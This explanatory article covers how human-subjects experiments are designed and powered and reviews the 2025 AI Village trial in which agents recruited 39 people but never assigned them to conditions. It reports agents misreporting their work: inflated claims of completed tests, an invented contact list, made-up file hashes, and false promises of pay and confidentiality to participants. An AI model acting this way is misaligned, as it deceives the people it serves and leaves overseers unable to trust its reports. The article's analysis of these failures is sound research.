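# Can AI agents carry out empirical research from start to finish, including experiments with people?

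## What an experiment with human participants requires

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly uses tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account to pursue a goal. In the past few years, companies and university groups have built agents to do empirical research, which involves choosing a question, gathering evidence and writing up the answer. Some of that research needs only a computer, but in a study of people, somebody also has to find the participants, get permission to study them, pay them, and show them something that measures what the study is about. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychology is still a natural place to try, since many of its experiments run online and need no laboratory.

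A researcher might want to know whether people trust an AI adviser more when it sounds confident or hesitant. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on a version of this question in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. Participants answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine.

### From a question to conditions

Nobody can test the question as it stands, because "trust" could mean several things. A participant might rate the adviser as trustworthy, say they would like to use it again, or give the same answer the adviser gave. Kim and colleagues measured all three, and the results differed. Participants whose adviser sometimes hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") agreed with it 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for participants who saw no hedging. They were also less willing to use it, but they rated it about as trustworthy.

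Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a different split. Each of their 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgment, written in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. When the wording was confident, 40.5% of participants flagged an error in the reasoning, compared with 50.4% when it was hedged. Reported trust barely changed, so the result of such an experiment may depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

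A hypothesis is a prediction, based on the question, that data could contradict. Here the hypothesis might be that people who read confident answers will give the adviser a higher average trust rating, on a seven-point scale, than people who read hesitant ones.

To test that, the researcher needs two versions of the adviser, which should differ only in tone. Each version is an experimental condition, a form of the treatment that some participants receive and others don't. Kim and colleagues took real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and, for the hesitant versions, replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge without changing the information. They had four conditions: no hedging, first-person hedging, impersonal hedging ("It's not clear, but…"), and no AI adviser.

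Participants are then randomly assigned to conditions. The textbook *Research Methods in Psychology* defines random assignment as giving each participant the same chance of ending up in any condition, so that the groups resemble each other at the start. If participants chose their own adviser instead, wary people might prefer the hesitant one, and low trust in that group would then reflect their wariness rather than the adviser's tone. Wariness would be what another textbook, *Experimental Research*, calls a confounding variable, which is something that varies along with the treatment and could explain the result in its place.

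*Experiment Basics* defines an experiment as a study designed to answer whether changes in one variable cause changes in another. A study without assigned conditions can't answer that question. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an AI adviser's tone affects trust. If every participant reads the same confident adviser and their trust in it averages 4.9 out of 7, the researcher has nothing to compare that average with. Asking people how confident their usual chatbot sounds and how far they trust it would produce a correlation, but people who already trust a chatbot may remember it as more confident. Both studies are surveys, and may be good ones, but neither shows how tone affects trust. The distinction matters for judging agents because, in a 2025 trial that Tekofsky describes in *Research Robots*, agents recruited 39 participants for a study of trust in AI recommendations but left out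 the experimental condition.

Researchers often want to vary more than one factor. A factorial design does this by making each combination of the factors' levels a condition. Suppose the adviser can be confident, neutral or hesitant, the topic can be medicine, law or travel, and the advice can be right or wrong. This 3×3×2 design has 18 conditions, or cells. A factorial design can reveal interactions. For example, hesitation might lower trust in medical advice but make no difference for travel, which a study of medicine alone could not show. But every added factor multiplies the number of versions that someone has to write, check and recruit participants for. Park and colleagues crossed three tones with four states of the reasoning (sound, or flawed in one of three ways) and two verdicts, which makes 24 combinations with an average of about 33 participants in each.

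### How many people

Trust ratings vary from person to person, so two small groups will differ a little even if tone has no effect. The sample has to be large enough for a real difference to stand out. For comparing the means of two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where n is the number of participants in each group and d is the effect size, the true difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings spread around their mean. The two z values come from the standard normal (bell) curve. The first, z₁, reflects how often the researcher will tolerate a false alarm. With a 5% two-sided error rate, an experiment on a tone that has no effect would still find a "significant" difference one time in twenty, in one direction or the other. The second, z₂, reflects statistical power, the probability that the study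 detects an effect of the given size if the effect exists.

The formula follows from how much results vary by chance. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error. A true difference of d standard deviations therefore equals d√(n/2) standard errors. The test counts a result as significant only if the observed difference exceeds z₁ standard errors. For that to happen as often as the researcher wants, the true difference must be z₁ + z₂ standard errors. Setting d√(n/2) equal to z₁ + z₂ and solving for n gives the formula.

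*Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, lists z₁ as 1.960 for a 5% two-sided error and z₂ as 0.842 for 80% power. Their sum is 2.802, and twice its square is about 15.7. For an effect of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), the researcher divides 15.7 by d², or 0.25, and gets 62.8, so the experiment needs about 63 people per group, or 126 in all. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) also gives 63 per group.

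The weak point is d, which the researcher has to guess. Because the formula squares d, overestimating it even slightly can make the planned sample much too small. Naqvi and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 175 participants per group for d = 0.3 and 393 for d = 0.2. If the true effect were 0.3, the 126-person study would have less than a 40% chance of finding it. Naqvi and colleagues also advise treating published effects as upper bounds, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they happen to overestimate the effect.

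There is reason to expect a small effect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedging cut willingness to use the adviser from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Judging by their standard errors, that is roughly a third of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 140 people per group. Kim and colleagues aimed for 432 people across the four conditions, based on their own power analysis.

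In a factorial design, the number of participants needed depends on which comparison the researcher wants to make. Comparing right advice with wrong advice in the 18-cell design takes 126 people, seven per cell, because the researcher can pool the cells into two groups of 63. Comparing any one cell with any other at the same power takes 63 people in every cell, or 1,134 in total.

Before the data come in, the researcher can fix all these choices in a preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses and analyses. This guards against the temptation to choose a hypothesis that fits the results. Kim and colleagues recorded thirteen outcomes, from agreement to time spent on each question. If tone affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure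 would differ, but a researcher free to choose the hypothesis afterwards has a good chance of finding something to report. Kim and colleagues preregistered their design, hypotheses, analysis plan and data collection, and disclosed their one small deviation.

### Permission, instrument and participants

Ethics approval is permission from a review board to run a study on people. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research, so changing an adviser's tone to see what people do would count. The rules cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, but they exempt many low-risk studies, including many anonymous surveys and, on certain conditions, harmless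 behavioural experiments with adults who agree beforehand. The adviser study might well be exempt. Federally supported research that isn't exempt may not begin until the institution has certified the board's approval. An agent could draft the whole application, but a person with authority to act for the institution would still have to sign for the institution's obligations.

Before they start, participants have to be told what they are consenting to, and somebody has to be able to keep any promise about payment or confidentiality. Park and colleagues told people that they could withdraw at any time without penalty. A study of this kind also deliberately shows people wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues reminded participants at the end that some of the medical information might have been inaccurate.

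The experiment then needs an instrument, which is the survey, task or web page that participants use to take part and give their data. For the adviser study, it has to show the consent form, pick a condition at random, display the answers in the right tone, collect the ratings and record each person's condition with their data. Kim and colleagues built theirs in Qualtrics, a commercial survey tool. They chose eight yes-or-no questions that lay people were unlikely to know the answers to, made the adviser right on exactly four, and tested the questions first to check that they weren't too easy.

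Faults in an experimental instrument can be hard to notice. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report that an error in the template for one of their online experiments kept the program from shuffling the trials, so they appeared in a fixed order. The page still worked, and people completed it. A missing condition can go unnoticed in the same way.

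Most online studies find participants through a recruitment platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplies people who take part for pay. The researcher sets the entry requirements, the fee and the number of places. Kim and colleagues paid $5 for an expected 20 minutes, aiming for $15 an hour. At that rate, before the platform's fees, 126 participants cost $630 and the 1,134 for the full factorial version cost $5,670.

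### Collecting the data and writing them up

Some people finish a study without paying attention, and some "participants" are bots. Kim and colleagues added attention checks, speed checks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. Over two weeks they collected 656 complete responses and excluded 252 of them, more than a third, under five preregistered criteria. At that rate, a researcher who needs 126 usable responses should plan to collect about 205. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because excluding people after seeing their answers is another way to influence the result.

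The simplest version of the adviser study can be analyzed with a t-test, the standard way to compare two averages. The analysis is harder when each participant answers several questions, because eight answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of eight people. Kim and colleagues used statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between questions. They also kept planned tests separate from exploratory ones. In a planned comparison, participants who saw first-person hedging got more answers right, 72.8% against 63.9%. The explanation that they had relied less on the adviser when it was wrong came from an analysis the paper labels as exploratory.

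The write-up should give readers enough detail to replicate the study and find its weaknesses. It should report the wording of each condition, how participants were assigned to groups, how many dropped out and why, and the effect size with its uncertainty. It should also report null results.

### Agents, scaffolds and "end to end"

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it can't open a survey site on its own. The software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and checks is called a scaffold. Typically, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a command, such as opening a page or running code. The scaffold carries out the command and sends back the result, and the model then chooses its next step. A study takes many such steps, often more than the model can process at once, so the scaffold also has to select what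 to keep in memory.

Scaffolds differ a great deal in how specialised they are. The agents that Tekofsky describes had general equipment: a computer each, tools for clicking and typing, internet access and a group chat. The system in *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) was much more specialised, with separate agents for ideas, methods, power analysis, coding, troubleshooting and review, and a master agent to coordinate them.

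Much also depends on whether an agent works through a screen or a programming interface. With a screen, it works as a person does. It looks at an image of the page, decides where to click, clicks, and looks again to see what happened. Menus move, pop-ups get in the way, and a CAPTCHA may stop the agent altogether. A programming interface lets one program send another a request in a fixed format. To recruit for the adviser study, the agent's code would send Prolific one message with the study's link, the fee and the number of places, and get back a confirmation or an error. An agent that fails at clicking through a form might manage the same step easily in code. Prystawski and colleagues recruited through Prolific's programming interface, and their program then checked with Prolific until the study was complete and downloaded the data.

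So "end to end", which should mean every stage from question to write-up, can describe research done with very different amounts of human help. People may supply any of the following.

| What people may supply | In the adviser experiment |
|---|---|
| The question | An instruction to study tone and trust, or a theory to test |
| The instrument | A working web page with the answers in each tone and the trust scale |
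| Approval | The review board's permission, and an investigator who answers for the study |
| Accounts | Logins for the survey tool, the web host and the recruitment platform |
| Money | Participants' pay, the platform's fees and the cost of running the model |
| The launch | A last check of the draft and the click that opens it to participants |
| Monitoring | Replies to participants' messages, and someone able to stop the study |

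Jagadish and colleagues call their system "fully autonomous". It works without human help during a run, but a researcher first gives it the task, the participants' instructions, the range of permitted experiments and two theories to start from. The pipeline that Wehr and colleagues call end-to-end runs from forming a hypothesis to formatting the manuscript, but people supplied ready-made tasks and ethics approval, checked and launched the study, and paid participants about $4,500. Two experimenters were available throughout data collection to handle messages from participants.

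## The 2025 trial in which agents recruited 39 people and lost the experiment

The agents in the AI Village had none of that help. The AI Village is a long-running public trial in which the organisation AI Digest gives agents from competing companies a series of open-ended goals to work on side by side. On 8 September 2025, AI Digest told them to "design, run and write up a human subjects experiment" and gave them two weeks. It provided no research question, survey, ethics approval or money to pay participants.

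Six agents worked on the goal: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each had a computer, which it used mainly through the screen, along with the group chat and a Google account with email and documents. Members of the public could watch but, unlike in the project's first months, could not write in the chat. An agent that got stuck could ask for a human helper.

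The agents had 30 hours, according to Tekofsky, who works on the project, or 36, according to the project's timeline. The higher figure probably includes a weekend, when the village does not run. The goal lasted twelve calendar days, ending on Friday 19 September, and the village ran for three hours a day at the time. Twelve days would make 36 hours, but only ten were weekdays, which makes 30.

Tekofsky's account appeared on the AI Village blog on 7 October 2025. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* is a day-by-day timeline written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, with a note that it may contain inaccuracies. One reason, given in the notes to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, is that the models that write these summaries don't see inside the agents' computer sessions, and the agents sometimes misreport what they did there. The timeline is therefore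 better evidence of what the agents told each other than of what they did. In both accounts, though, 39 people responded and the study had no working experimental conditions. Researchers can apply for access to the full logs through the dataset.

### The design

When the agents discussed what to study, Gemini and Opus 4.1 proposed topics on which an AI might have something unusual to offer. GPT-5 summarised their ideas and then posted a complete plan. The others accepted it, and Tekofsky thinks this was mainly because it was the longest contribution so far. The study would measure how far people trust recommendations from an AI and, according to the timeline, how the AI's personality affects that trust.

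Opus 4.1 proposed an experiment with 126 participants. Its 3×3×2 design had 18 conditions, and the agents planned five scenarios for each, so the experiment would have needed 90 stimuli, the material that participants read and react to. Tekofsky's post instead gives 90 "conditions", and she remembered 120 in an interview some months later, Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. The timeline's figure of 90 stimuli is the most plausible because 18 times 5 is 90.

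Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made plans involving rooms, time slots and human experimenters, none of which existed. In the interview, Tekofsky said the agents also assumed they had an ethics board and money for participants, as though they were designing a study at a university. She suspects this comes partly from the models' training data, where the researchers are human and can do things an agent can't.

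These inventions wasted planning time, and some of them got into text that the agents wrote for participants. Sonnet drafted a pre-screening questionnaire that offered more than the agents could deliver. GPT-5 built its own survey in Tally, an online form builder. Tekofsky thought it made much more sense than the one the agents eventually used, but it promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, both of which were fictional. GPT-5 never showed the survey to the other agents or to any participant.

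On Thursday 11 September, the fourth working day, Zak, one of the organisers, told the agents to stop documenting software faults, pick something they could do with a computer and an internet connection, and start running it. Tekofsky explains that the organisers were worried about participants, because the agents had settled on a design that would promise people money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they could provide. The organisers suggested a design that didn't need them and reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers to find people.

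### The "bug" in the links

Most of the software faults that Zak mentioned were probably the agents' own mistakes. The agents had been cataloguing supposed bugs for weeks. According to AI Digest, a staff member had told them during the previous goal, a debate tournament, that he suspected operator error, and they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs when they tested their reports. They kept cataloguing anyway. Over the two weeks of the experiment, o3 brought its list to 26 bugs, and GPT-5 spent nearly all its time helping.

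The most damaging entry, B-026, described Google Drive links that worked for a while and then returned a 404 ("page not found") error. The spreadsheet with the power calculations went through six versions because each link seemed to stop working, some after eight minutes and others after as long as 22 hours. o3 drew a graph that showed links failing on their sixth use.

Tekofsky suspects that o3 made up the counting. She attributes the broken links to the agents themselves, which she says damaged them when condensing their memories. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the village's current setup, in which the system prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down what to remember, and the agent then starts afresh with only its notes. A Google Drive link contains a long string of arbitrary characters. If an agent drops one while taking notes, the link in its notes won't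 work, and the agent no longer has the correct link to compare it with.

One agent came close to working this out when it told the others in the chat that a 404 error pointed to a wrong address rather than a missing permission, but the bug stayed on the list. About two weeks after the experiment, the agents were given a week to help each other with recurring problems. That week, o3 said its main weakness was blaming external bugs, such as glitches in Google Drive, when its own approach might be at fault. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote, quotes this statement.

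Problems with links also made the agents abandon their first survey. After Zak's message, three agents each tried to make a Google Form, but the others got a 404 error whenever they opened one. After about an hour they switched to Typeform, a commercial form builder, where Opus 4.1 made the survey that participants eventually took. Typeform's free plan allowed only ten responses. On Monday 15 September the agents had to work out which of them owned the account (it was Opus), and Zak then upgraded it to a $59-a-month plan that allowed 1,000 responses.

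The next day Zak had to step in again, because the agents were still promising confidentiality. They couldn't offer it, since anyone can watch the agents' sessions on the village's website, including any in which an agent opens people's answers. The agents removed the promise and added a warning that the public could see the responses.

### Finding 39 people

Recruitment went badly on almost every channel. Reddit's network security blocked the agents, Discord showed them CAPTCHAs they couldn't solve, and signing in to LinkedIn with a Google account led to a loop of errors. Twitter had suspended some of their accounts. o3 tried to register on Hacker News, a technology forum, but missed the "not a robot" box and spent an hour waiting for a confirmation email. When it went back to tick the box, it failed the audio challenge that followed. Gemini, which Tekofsky says had lost access to LinkedIn,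 Reddit and Twitter, gave up on recruitment and waited for a human to help.

These barriers are weak evidence of how well the agents can do research. The agents could get around them by asking a person to post for them, but most of their requests for a helper expired unanswered. One helper posted the survey on one of the eight Discord servers the agents had chosen.

That left email and the Twitter accounts that still worked. According to the timeline, Opus 4.1 sent more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford personal messages about their research, but got almost no participants that way. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the main recruitment drive. Sonnet sent a large batch of emails, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. Both reports may be right, since both agents could have sent emails.

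Neither account breaks the 39 responses down by channel. But if the professors didn't respond and most of Sonnet's addresses didn't exist, Twitter probably supplied most of the participants. Some may well have been following the project already. Tekofsky notes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the village's viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers. That would be a serious limitation in a study of trust in AI, because people who watch AI agents for fun may trust AI more than others do, or may have seen enough of its mistakes to trust it less. The sample also leaned heavily towards men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees.

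Still, by the end the agents had persuaded 39 people, 31% of the target, to fill in a survey without pay. Most of them apparently responded in the last few days.

Two of the six agents did nearly all the work. Opus 4.1 wrote the survey, ran a pilot and analysed the data, and Sonnet found the participants. Grok 4 had taken on the stimuli, but it could hardly operate its computer, so Opus took over. AI Digest's *Grok 4*, another profile by Claude Sonnet 4.5, says Grok spent the whole last working day before the experiment trying to delete placeholder text from a Google document. By the eighth day of the experiment it was playing a game. Gemini tested the survey and, at the end, wrote a report on everything that had gone wrong. o3 and GPT-5 were busy with the list of bugs, so the six agents together spent far less than 180 hours, or 30 each, on the study itself.

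### The missing assignment

On Friday 19 September, a little over half an hour into the last session, Opus 4.1 exported the responses from Typeform and found no record of which condition each person had been in. According to the timeline, the survey collected the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents had meant to use for random assignment, but none of them had built the step that would do this, so nobody had been assigned to a condition. The question itself was also odd. Tekofsky says it asked people about their feelings towards the digit.

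The digit alone couldn't have assigned people to all 18 conditions in any case, because it has only ten possible values. It could have split people into two groups, odd and even, or chosen among the five scenarios with two digits for each, but ten values don't divide evenly among the three levels of a factor. To fill all 18 conditions equally, the agents needed a random number from 1 to 18.

Assigning people by the last digit of their birth year would also have been risky with this sample. People aged 25 to 34 were born in about ten different years, so each last digit corresponds to roughly one year in that group. If the agents had put digits 1 to 5 in one condition and the rest in another, nearly everyone in their early thirties would have been in the first condition and nearly everyone in their late twenties in the second. Age could then have caused any difference in trust. An odd-even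 split would mostly have avoided this problem.

Tekofsky has described the fault in two ways. In her October post, she wrote that the agents left out the experimental condition and merged it with the recruitment form. In her review of the year, she wrote that the design "lacked a control condition", which is less helpful. The design on paper had 18 conditions to compare with each other, but the participants only took a survey. Adding a control group would have changed nothing unless the form sent people to it.

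Nobody could repair this error afterwards, because every participant had answered the same form. Sorting them into groups by birth year would have compared people whom the agents had treated identically. One agent correctly wrote in the chat that the error was unrecoverable.

The agents had at least one good chance to notice the problem before the launch, when Opus ran a pilot in which Gemini, Sonnet and Opus itself filled in the form. Checking whether those three responses recorded each participant's condition would have exposed the gap. Instead, Opus treated the test entries as data about people. It calculated sample statistics from them and concluded that the pilot sample was biased, because all three participants were young and had answered "prefer not to say" when asked their gender.

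AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1*, also by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds that Opus wrote a statistical analysis program with 17 functions while the others were struggling to recruit. Any program that compares conditions needs to know which condition each response belongs to, so running Opus's program on the pilot data would have been another way to find the error, with days to spare.

The agents had more than two hours left when they found it, enough to build a second version of the form but probably not to find many new participants. According to the timeline, they spent the final hours trying to document the link bug and had trouble sharing the files meant to prove it. In a sense, they did complete the write-up that the goal called for, since Gemini's final report described the experiment's failure and didn't present the survey as a result.

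### What the sample could have shown

Suppose the assignment had worked and the agents had settled for two conditions. With 39 people, that means 19 or 20 per group. Turning the usual sample-size formula around gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect:

d = (z₁ + z₂) √(2/n)

At the 5% error rate and 80% power used earlier, with 19.5 people per group, the result is about 0.9 standard deviations.

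That is a very large effect. The average person in one group would give a higher trust rating than about 82% of the people in the other. A study with 39 people would have had less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation, roughly what Kim and colleagues found for hedging, and about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. A finding of no significant difference would therefore have been very weak evidence that there was no effect.

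Reaching the full target of 126 people would have helped less than it seems, because the agents had designed an experiment with 18 conditions. Opus had probably planned to compare two halves of the sample, since 126 is the number of people needed to compare two groups at d = 0.5.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect detected with 80% power (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 people in two groups | 19–20 | 0.9 |
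| 126 people, two levels of one factor | 63 | 0.5 |
| 126 people, two of the three levels of a factor | 42 | 0.6 |
| 126 people, one condition against another | 7 | 1.5 |

If anything, the figure for seven people per condition is too optimistic, because the formula uses an approximation that works poorly in very small groups.

Interactions, the main reason to cross several factors, are harder to detect than simple differences. If a friendly manner raised trust by half a standard deviation in one setting and did nothing in another, even a study with only two manners and two settings would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the settings. The agents could have reduced this problem, though not solved it, by having each of the 126 people judge several scenarios, because a person's average over five ratings is steadier than a single rating.

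The 39 responses do contain some information as a survey. If they were a random sample of some population, they would give its average trust rating with a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, and they could reveal a correlation between two answers if it were stronger than about 0.44. But the sample was not random, because it consisted of people who happened to see the link and chose to answer.

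### How much the agents did themselves

In her review of the year, Tekofsky counts recruiting the 39 participants among achievements that were "almost fully autonomous". But in her October post, she writes that many of the agents' most effective actions came from human prompting, and that the recruitment methods the organisers had suggested worked best.

The agents chose the topic, the design and the form builder, Typeform. They wrote the survey and the recruitment messages, and tried many recruitment channels that nobody had suggested. The organisers got them to give up a study they couldn't run, paid for a Typeform upgrade so the survey could take more than ten responses, and had them remove a promise they couldn't keep. Without the upgrade, the study would have ended at ten participants unless the agents had found another form builder. If the organisers hadn't got them to give up the unworkable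 study, the agents might have gone on planning or recruited people with an offer of money that didn't exist.

The organisers' help mattered a great deal to whether the agents had any participants and whether those participants knew what they were agreeing to, but it did nothing for the experiment itself. Neither account mentions any message from the organisers about the missing conditions, which fits the project's aim of seeing what the agents would do by themselves. This makes the failure to assign participants to conditions the clearest evidence in the trial about the agents' own research ability. No website stopped Opus from making a second version of the survey, whereas the bans and CAPTCHAs had external causes and might never have affected an agent with a programming interface.

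Tekofsky concludes that the agents could design a good experiment and carry out a bad one, but couldn't carry out a good one. That seems to overrate the design. It had the right form, with crossed factors and a power calculation, but the sample was far too small for most of the comparisons it was meant to make. It also depended on rooms, staff and money that the agents didn't have. A good design has to be feasible with the available resources, and a researcher with no budget and two weeks would have done better with two conditions and one scenario.

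The agents could probably have run an experiment of that size. They could have made two copies of the form, each with a different version of the AI's recommendation, and sent people with odd birth years to one and people with even birth years to the other. This would have required no complicated logic in the form and no more participants than they recruited anyway. It could have detected only very large effects, but it would have been an experiment. Instead, when the agents cut down their original plan, they dropped the comparison and kept only the survey. The trial was a single run, so it can't show how often agents would make this mistake.

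In the agents' defence, Tekofsky points out that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes. She gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since beginners do plan studies that are too big and some forget the control group. The comparison works less well for the other failures in the trial. A student generally knows whether the room they plan to use exists. Students also usually have a supervisor, who might have asked to see each version of the survey before it went out. In the village, the organisers checked what the agents were promising people, but the agents that had left out the experimental conditions were also responsible for checking that they were included.

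## Failures that recur when agents pursue open-ended goals for weeks

A single trial can't show whether leaving out the conditions was an accident or a habit. But the Village has run on weekdays since April 2025, and its agents made related mistakes while organising an event, running online shops and promoting a website. Between April and December 2025, AI Digest gave 19 models a total of 16 goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. Most goals ran only once, so Tekofsky describes the results as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. Many of the published accounts are again summaries written by models.

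### Plans that outgrow the work

In August 2025 the agents had a few days without a set goal and a new tool for asking people to do things in the physical world. The organisers encouraged them to think of uses for it. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, who observes the Village but doesn't work on it, describes how the agents' plan for a "Global Data Mosaic" grew in about five minutes. Claude Opus 4 suggested a collective artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cut this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, QR codes at every location and a schedule covering 24 time zones, and o3 began a flowchart for the data.

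Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense given the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, a list of locations may need metadata, and metadata may need a dashboard. An agent could propose another component in one chat message, and the others replied that the idea was "brilliant". Nobody had to estimate the total work. The trust study had a similar fault. Each factor was reasonable to vary, but together they made 18 conditions.

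The agents produced very little of the Mosaic. According to AI Digest, they lost two full days because only o3 could open the Google Form for submissions. A person eventually found the right link, but agents using one version of Firefox couldn't type in the form. In its longer account, AI Digest credits some of the ideas to different agents and reports that they spent hours on prompt libraries and curation rules for a related photo project.

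The same thing had just happened with a goal closer to research. In July the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended work and test themselves on it. The agents wrote documentation for two weeks, until the organisers told them to start testing. Opus 4 then claimed to have completed more than 50 tests, although Tekofsky says it had done only a fraction of them.

This failure also occurs outside the Village's software. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents had to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

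### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one named after the story and o3's invented list, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

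All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list. The chat was still open to the public, and several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A program calculates a hash from a file's contents, so o3 must have made these up too.

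Tekofsky estimates that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. The goal ran for 48 hours, so the agents spent about a sixth of it looking for something that didn't exist.

One possible reason o3 made things up is that it used placeholders. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025), Tekofsky described giving o3 an empty memory and asking it to open a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it made up a name and password to use for the time being. She suspected that when o3 later condensed its notes, it would lose the information that such details were fake. She found that o3 often made up placeholders and that none of the Village's other models had this habit, though she gives no counts.

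The other agents then made the error much worse by writing o3's claim into their own memories. An agent that reads "we have 93 contacts" in its notes may not be able to tell whether it saw the list or heard about it from o3. Four agents with the same note can look like four independent sources, even though they all got it from one agent. An organiser eventually told them that one agent had probably hallucinated the lost sign-ups and that they had all then recorded them.

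o3 invented other resources for the event as well. It started the search for a venue with a budget that didn't exist, and Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. o3 also insisted that it had a phone and could call venues for the team.

### How details disappear from memory

Binksmith explains that each prompt to an agent in the Village contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, a reminder of the goal, the agent's memory, and recent messages and actions.

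After about 40 actions, the agent consolidates its memory. The software adds the agent's latest note to the end of that memory and starts a new session. The prompt no longer includes the earlier screenshots and reasoning, so the agent loses access to anything it left out of the note unless it goes looking for it.

The memory grows with every session and eventually gets too long itself, so the agent has to condense all of it. The organisers ask the agent to keep as much as it can and don't allow extremely short rewrites. This limits how much the agent discards but doesn't ensure that it keeps the right details.

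Suppose an agent builds a web form and checks that the page loads, but doesn't test the submit button. Its first note might read "form loads, submit button untested". A later rewrite might shorten this to "form finished". The agent then works from its notes rather than from what it saw, so it has no reason to doubt them. Kozobarich says that agents often catch such mistakes within a session, because they can still check their action logs, but that after several summaries only the conclusion is left. Claude Opus 4.5 described the problem similarly: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

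When an agent rewrites its memory, it can also change the reason for a conclusion. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were talking to themselves in circles, and it made a list of threads to avoid. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that the original note was mild. When Gemini later condensed its memory, it kept the instruction to avoid the threads but replaced the reason with a much more alarming one, the need to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

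The same process could explain the missing assignment in the trust study. An early note might have recorded that the survey asked for a digit of the birth year and that somebody still had to use it to assign people to conditions. A shorter version might have stated that the survey assigned people by birth year, which would have made the unfinished task look finished.

This is only a hypothesis. In its favour, the question about the digit stayed in the survey after it had lost its purpose, and Tekofsky blames the broken links in the same trial on agents condensing their memories. Also, at least in the setup Binksmith describes, every prompt repeated the organisers' goal, whereas the agents had to remember or look up their own design requirements. But perhaps no agent ever took on the job of building the assignment, or perhaps they thought asking for the digit was enough. Neither would be a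 memory failure. Researchers with access to the Village's data could look for the last note that listed the step as unfinished. If there never was one, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

Keeping more records has helped less than one might expect. Agents can now search the Village's history, and they leave themselves handoff notes and lists of lessons. Kozobarich finds that they rarely go back to them and have to relearn the same lessons. She compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, in which written records made information more stable only when other agents read and reused them.

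### Misclicks that agents report as bugs

An agent can mistake its own misclick for a broken button, because the next screenshot looks the same in both cases. To tell which happened, it has to try again in a different way, which Gemini 2.5 Pro often didn't do. During a summer 2025 competition to run the most profitable online shop, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. It also filled its memory with reports of faulty software, which Tekofsky suggests made it expect the next problem to be a bug too.

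In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro were still blaming the software for their problems. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes their "Atlas of Friction", which had entries such as "Search Bar Resistance" and "The Toast Blockade". An organiser told them that the cause was nearly always their own wrong input. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a user guide that included the rule that the environment is stable and the agents are clumsy.

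By summer 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a hostile intelligence was working against it through its computer. The organisers asked the other agents to help, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts that they talked Gemini out of the idea in nine minutes. Gemini resumed its assigned goals but was no better at them than before. It still couldn't click accurately, and it went back to blaming its misclicks on bugs. Memory loss doesn't explain this, since the correction was still in its memory a week later.

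However, agents can't assume that every fault is their own. During one 2026 goal, GPT-5.2's website didn't update because a feature of GitHub, the service that hosted its code, was off for its account. AI Digest says this problem was real and an administrator had to step in.

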